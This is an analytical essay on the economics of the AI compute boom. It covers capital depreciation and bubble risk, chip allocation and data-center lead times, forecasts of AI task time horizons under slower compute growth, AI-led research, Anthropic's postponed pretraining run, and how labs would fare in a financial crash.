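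Caballero's argument can hold even if AI capital wears out quickly, as long as owners keep replacing it. For replacement to be worthwhile, the wages that the capital saves each year must cover both its loss in value and the return that owners require. In the example, a dollar of AI capital earns 8.9 cents a year. Depreciation costs 5.7 cents and owners require about 3 cents, which leaves almost nothing. If everything else stays the same, the prosperous outcome disappears once capital loses more than about 5.2 percent of its value a year. The rate is 5 percent in the example, while Wachter and Wachter use 25 percent for AI equipment.

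Buildings and power connections last longer than chips, so a data center as a whole loses value more slowly than its chips do. At Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt site, computing equipment is about two thirds of the cost. If that equipment loses 25 percent of its value a year and the rest loses 5 percent, the whole site loses a little more than 18 percent. AI capital would then have to earn at least twice as much per dollar as in Caballero's example. Lenders and shareholders disagree about whether it will.

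Rapid wear also has an advantage, because it removes surplus equipment sooner. Suppose executives build for a 2.7-fold rise in productivity and get a 1.8-fold one, so that companies own 50 percent more equipment than they need. If the companies stop buying, the surplus would wear out in about 17 months at 25 percent a year, but would take almost eight years at 5 percent. Their suppliers would get no orders from them in the meantime, and the shareholders and lenders who paid for the surplus would still have lost their money.

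Wachter and Wachter draw a more hopeful lesson from American railroads. The network grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916 as later investors kept adding to it, then shrank mainly because of cars and highways. Most of the track was eventually abandoned, but only after decades of use. They argue that AI investment should be judged by whether the productivity gain justifies it when companies make it, since those companies will have to replace most of the hardware within four years anyway. This is a fair reply to the complaint that chips don't last, but the short life of the hardware gives AI investors less time to be proved right than railroad investors had.

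### Does the boom have to fail?

In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, the economist Servaas Storm calls the data center boom a bubble that will do serious social and financial damage when it pops. Storm considers it reckless for the country to bet on scaling, which means improving AI by training larger models with more computing power.

None of the three models implies that the AI investment boom is certain to fail. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the spending pays off if productivity in the AI sector rises as much as executives seem to expect. The BIS paper finds that only a strong productivity gain can sustain the boom, a demanding but not impossible condition. In Caballero's model, the economy can benefit even though investors are wrong from the start.

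Storm's prediction therefore comes true only if AI earns too little or investors lose patience too soon. Models kept improving through 2026 as companies spent more on computing, so the bet on capability has held up well. The financial part of the warning is harder to dismiss, because what customers pay for better models may not cover the cost of the chips.

A bust could also ruin some companies and spare others. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* notes that chipmakers may already have been paid, while data center developers do not know how long their equipment will stay useful, and the valuations of AI labs may depend on circular financing and aggressive profit assumptions. Each of the three models treats AI as a single sector or a contest among similar companies, so none can show which companies would fail first.

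## How spending sets the size of training runs and the pace of progress

A small share of the chips in new data centers trains the next AI models, whether or not the data centers ever earn back their cost. Labs can therefore make their training runs larger for a while by using more of the chips that already exist, and even a lot of new construction doesn't necessarily lead to larger runs. Over several years, though, runs can't keep growing unless the supply of chips grows too.

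### Where the chips go

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, measures computing capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), it estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. OpenAI could use about 1.7 million, up from 400,000 a year earlier. Together, the five best-supplied labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the total. Companies used the rest for work such as choosing posts for social media feeds, running open-weight models and generating images.

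Labs also divide their compute between serving customers, experiments and final training runs. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, mostly on research and development, and estimated that serving customers took less than a third (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Much of a lab's research compute goes to experiments that test ideas before a final run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that final runs take a tenth of research compute, based on an analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending.

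If OpenAI divided its compute in those proportions at the end of 2025, its final training runs used about 113,000 H100-equivalents on average (1.7 million × 2/3 × 1/10). That is 0.7 percent of the chips running worldwide.

Labs rarely publish the cost of a run, but Anthropic's spending allows two rough estimates. If a tenth of the roughly $6 billion it spent on research compute in the first half of 2026 went to training runs, that would be about $600 million, perhaps spread over several models. Anthropic also agreed in spring 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. A three-month run using all of that capacity would cost up to $3.75 billion. Both estimates are several times the $170 million that Stanford's AI Index estimated for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B in 2024.

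Epoch AI's growth estimates vary a lot depending on what it measures. The spending figures come from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by Josh You, and the chip sales figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

| What is growing | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Compute used in the largest training runs | 4 to 5 times |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times |
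| Capacity of the largest single data center | 3.3 times |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter | 2.5 times |
| Length of a training run | 1.4 times |

The figure for training runs is the least certain, because Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025.

### Runs that outgrow the supply of chips

Training compute has grown faster than chip sales partly because training runs have become longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI doubts that runs of more than about nine months make economic sense. On the current trend, labs will reach that limit around 2027.

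Labs can also move compute from experiments to final training runs. Suppose a lab's research compute triples every year while the compute for its final runs grows fivefold, starting from a tenth of the total. The final runs will need 17 percent of the total after one year, 28 percent after two and 46 percent after three. By then, the share left for experiments, which researchers use to find better algorithms, will have fallen by about two fifths.

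The leading labs have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI gives an example in which two labs start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's triples. They would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry's. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to quadruple compute each year would then require companies to more than double their capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion.

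A construction boom can also add chips that do little for training. Labs with more customers than they can serve have reason to use new chips to serve them. The chips themselves have also changed, and according to Epoch AI, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Some of the extra spending bought no extra compute, because rents for AI chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026.

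### Waiting for a bigger building

Until about 2024, a lab that wanted a larger training run could usually fit more chips into an existing data center. Sequoia Capital's *Steel, Servers and Power* argued that this had ended. A cluster could grow from 15,000 to 25,000 chips in the same building, but a 300,000-chip cluster needed a new building, which added 18 to 24 months of construction to the 6 to 12 months a lab took to train a model.

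Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* extends the argument to larger sums.

| Lab's investment in compute | What takes the time | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or a power plant | 2–3 years |
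| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait for results. This slows growth because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold increase and see what the resulting model earns before deciding on the next. If each tenfold step takes two years, compute grows 3.2-fold a year, compared with 2.2-fold for three-year steps and 1.8-fold for four-year steps. Epoch AI estimated that longer waits would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

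So far investors have been less patient than this argument assumes. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's amended filing lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, some of which run until 2045 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)). Anthropic is therefore ordering capacity for models it will train long after it learns how much the next one earns. Builders can also work faster than the table suggests. xAI finished the first stage of Colossus 1 in 122 days.

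Lenders have also committed money before seeing results. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for Google-designed chips that Anthropic will lease. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of that, up to a limit. Lenders charged 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt and 8.5 percent on the unprotected $4.5 billion, which they also agreed would be repaid last. Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs. Two months later, lenders raised the price of insuring AI companies' debt to record levels.

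The effect of construction times is easier to see in individual sites. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024. It projects that Colossus 2 will be the largest from July 2026, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and that no meaningfully larger site will open until the second half of 2027. Two sites with more than three times that capacity should then open within weeks of each other. Until then, a lab that wants a larger run can train for longer or link several sites, though companies have so far linked sites only on a smaller scale.

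### If compute grew more slowly

METR uses the term "time horizon" for the length of task that a model can complete half the time. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes, compared with at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Whitfill and colleagues estimated what would happen to the trend if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two parts:

- A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms.
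- Algorithms improve as labs spend compute on experiments, though good ideas may become harder to find.

Time horizons and research compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Under the model, that is possible only if the two growth rates are proportional:

Growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so twofold growth is half as fast as fourfold growth. If compute growth slows by half, so does the growth of time horizons.

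Whitfill and colleagues tested one implication on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family the algorithms are nearly the same and only the compute differs, so each tenfold increase in compute should lengthen the horizon by about the same factor. They found that each tenfold increase multiplied the horizon by roughly 2.8, and a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation. But the test covered only two families, most of the horizons were estimates from other benchmarks, and the gains seemed to shrink for the largest models.

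One forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. A model that can complete month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend implies. If the shrinking gains are real, the delays are longer, and even for week-long tasks the delay grows from two years to seven.

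Progress has already overtaken the forecast's dates, so the size of the delay is more useful than the dates themselves. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 129 days, a 16-hour horizon will grow to a working month in a little over a year. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a critique from October 2026, refits METR's data with other statistical models and questions how useful the measure is. Errors in single scores matter less here than an error in the growth rate, which would change every date in the forecast.

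The following example uses the model to work out the cost of a two-year slowdown, under these assumptions:

- The time horizon starts at 16 hours.
- It doubles every seven months, the average for 2019 to 2025, while compute grows fourfold a year.
- Compute growth falls to twofold a year for two years and then recovers.
- Models improve as soon as the compute arrives.

| | No slowdown | Slowdown | Slowdown, but algorithms keep improving at the old rate |
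|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| After 1 year | 52 | 29 | 38 |
| After 2 years | 172 | 52 | 92 |
| After 3 years | 565 | 172 | 303 |

In the middle column, labs make one normal year of progress over two slow years. A model that can do a month's work (about 170 hours) therefore arrives a year late, and labs stay a year behind where they would have been, even after growth recovers. Because researchers also improve algorithms, the delay would be about 11 months if labs kept hiring through the slowdown.

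The last column relies on Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3.5 a year. Effective compute grows 14-fold a year (4 × 3.5) before the slowdown and sevenfold (2 × 3.5) during it, and the delay is about six months. Algorithms would have to improve sevenfold a year to cancel the slowdown, which is about 1.55 times as fast as before on a log scale.

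### Whether AI can do the research instead

Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithms improve only as fast as labs can run experiments. Many people in the field expect AI systems to do a growing share of the research, in which case progress could speed up with no additional hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, concludes that there is a good chance the wait for compute-heavy experiments would not prevent this acceleration.

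Anthropic has published the most direct evidence that AI's role in research is growing. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Claude models, and it doesn't measure how much Claude sped up the work.

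If AI did its 26 percent instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, research would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. That is less than the 1.55 needed to cancel the slowdown in the example. An AI share of 36 percent would be enough, and Anthropic's share rose well beyond that in six months.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that its internal index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

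The two reports can both be right, because Anthropic measured who led the work and DeepMind measured how fast models improved. If experiments are waiting for chips, AI can take over much of the work without speeding it up much. DeepMind's measure is more relevant to the pace of progress, since it records results. But it is an internal index, and by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was calling AI's help in building newer models a major factor in recent gains. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its answer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as putting AI-led research at the core of the company's business plan.

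AI systems that do research need chips too. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*). A lab short of compute would have to ration these agents along with its experiments. AI-led research therefore probably makes progress less dependent on compute, but still dependent on it, and the last column of the table is a more plausible outcome of a slowdown than the first.

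### The run that Anthropic postponed

A lab can also delay a training run because it believes AI is improving quickly. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the longest stage of a training run. The company wanted at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and to protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

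He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

The two judgments are compatible, because Amodei was describing the loss to one company and the forecasters were describing the effect on the whole field. Rival labs kept training, and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. Waiting also makes up for part of the loss, because if Anthropic's compute keeps growing fourfold a year, a run that starts six weeks later can use about 17 percent more of it.

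The delay is good evidence that belief in fast progress can hold back a run, since Anthropic gave up time that its rivals could use, but it does not show that such a belief lowers spending. Anthropic announced no cut to its chip orders, and the computers it had set aside could do other work. In October Mowshowitz concluded from the company's filing that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later it had slowed down alone, but only by weeks. Lifland wanted far more, a pause in AI research and development followed by negotiations with China.

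### What a crash would do to the labs

Computing capacity would keep growing after a crash, because new chips would add to the old ones. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025 and that a dollar buys about 30 percent more computing power each year. If spending on chips halved and stayed at that level, and owners kept their old chips running, total compute would still grow about 40 percent a year. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, time horizons would then lengthen about a third as fast as they do when compute triples each year.

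The strongest labs might slow down less than that, because they could take a larger share of the chips. Google's and Meta's labs belong to companies with large profits from other businesses. Anthropic has no such business, but it had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and owes $70.7 billion for computing and other purchases in the year to September 2027. It could pay those bills without new money from investors.

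After that, Anthropic depends on revenue growth. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of its obligations before the end of 2030. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level, Anthropic would take in about $286 billion by the end of 2030. Adding the $131 billion brings the total to $417 billion, which is less than those obligations even before salaries and other costs. The $81 billion that investors paid for its shares in November would close the gap if all of it went to the company, and would leave $46 billion for every other cost over four years. So Anthropic could survive a crash in its share price much more easily than a long stall in revenue. If Anthropic stopped paying for its leased chips, Broadcom could lose up to $29 billion.

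In a crash, weaker labs would probably lose their chips to stronger ones, as happened even in the shortage of 2026, when xAI rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Labs without large revenue would struggle to raise money, and the companies renting them compute would look for new customers at lower prices. The largest training runs could then keep growing while fewer labs were able to attempt them. A lab that had signed long contracts at 2026 prices would gain less from cheap compute than one that had waited.

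Chinese developers would enter a crash with less compute and less revenue than American ones. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI (Epoch AI, *The finances of AI*). Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). Zhipu AI and MiniMax would be more exposed than the labs inside Alibaba and Tencent, as they were in the Kimi K3 sell-off. American export controls would also keep most Chinese developers from buying the surplus chips.

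Even so, a crash confined to American companies could narrow their lead over Chinese labs. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and Epoch AI found that open-weight models, the best of them Chinese, trail closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities. In the worked example, two years of slower compute growth set a lab back by six months to a year, about as long as that lead. Chinese labs would catch up only if their own progress held steady, and it might not, because some of it comes from following methods the leaders have already shown to work.
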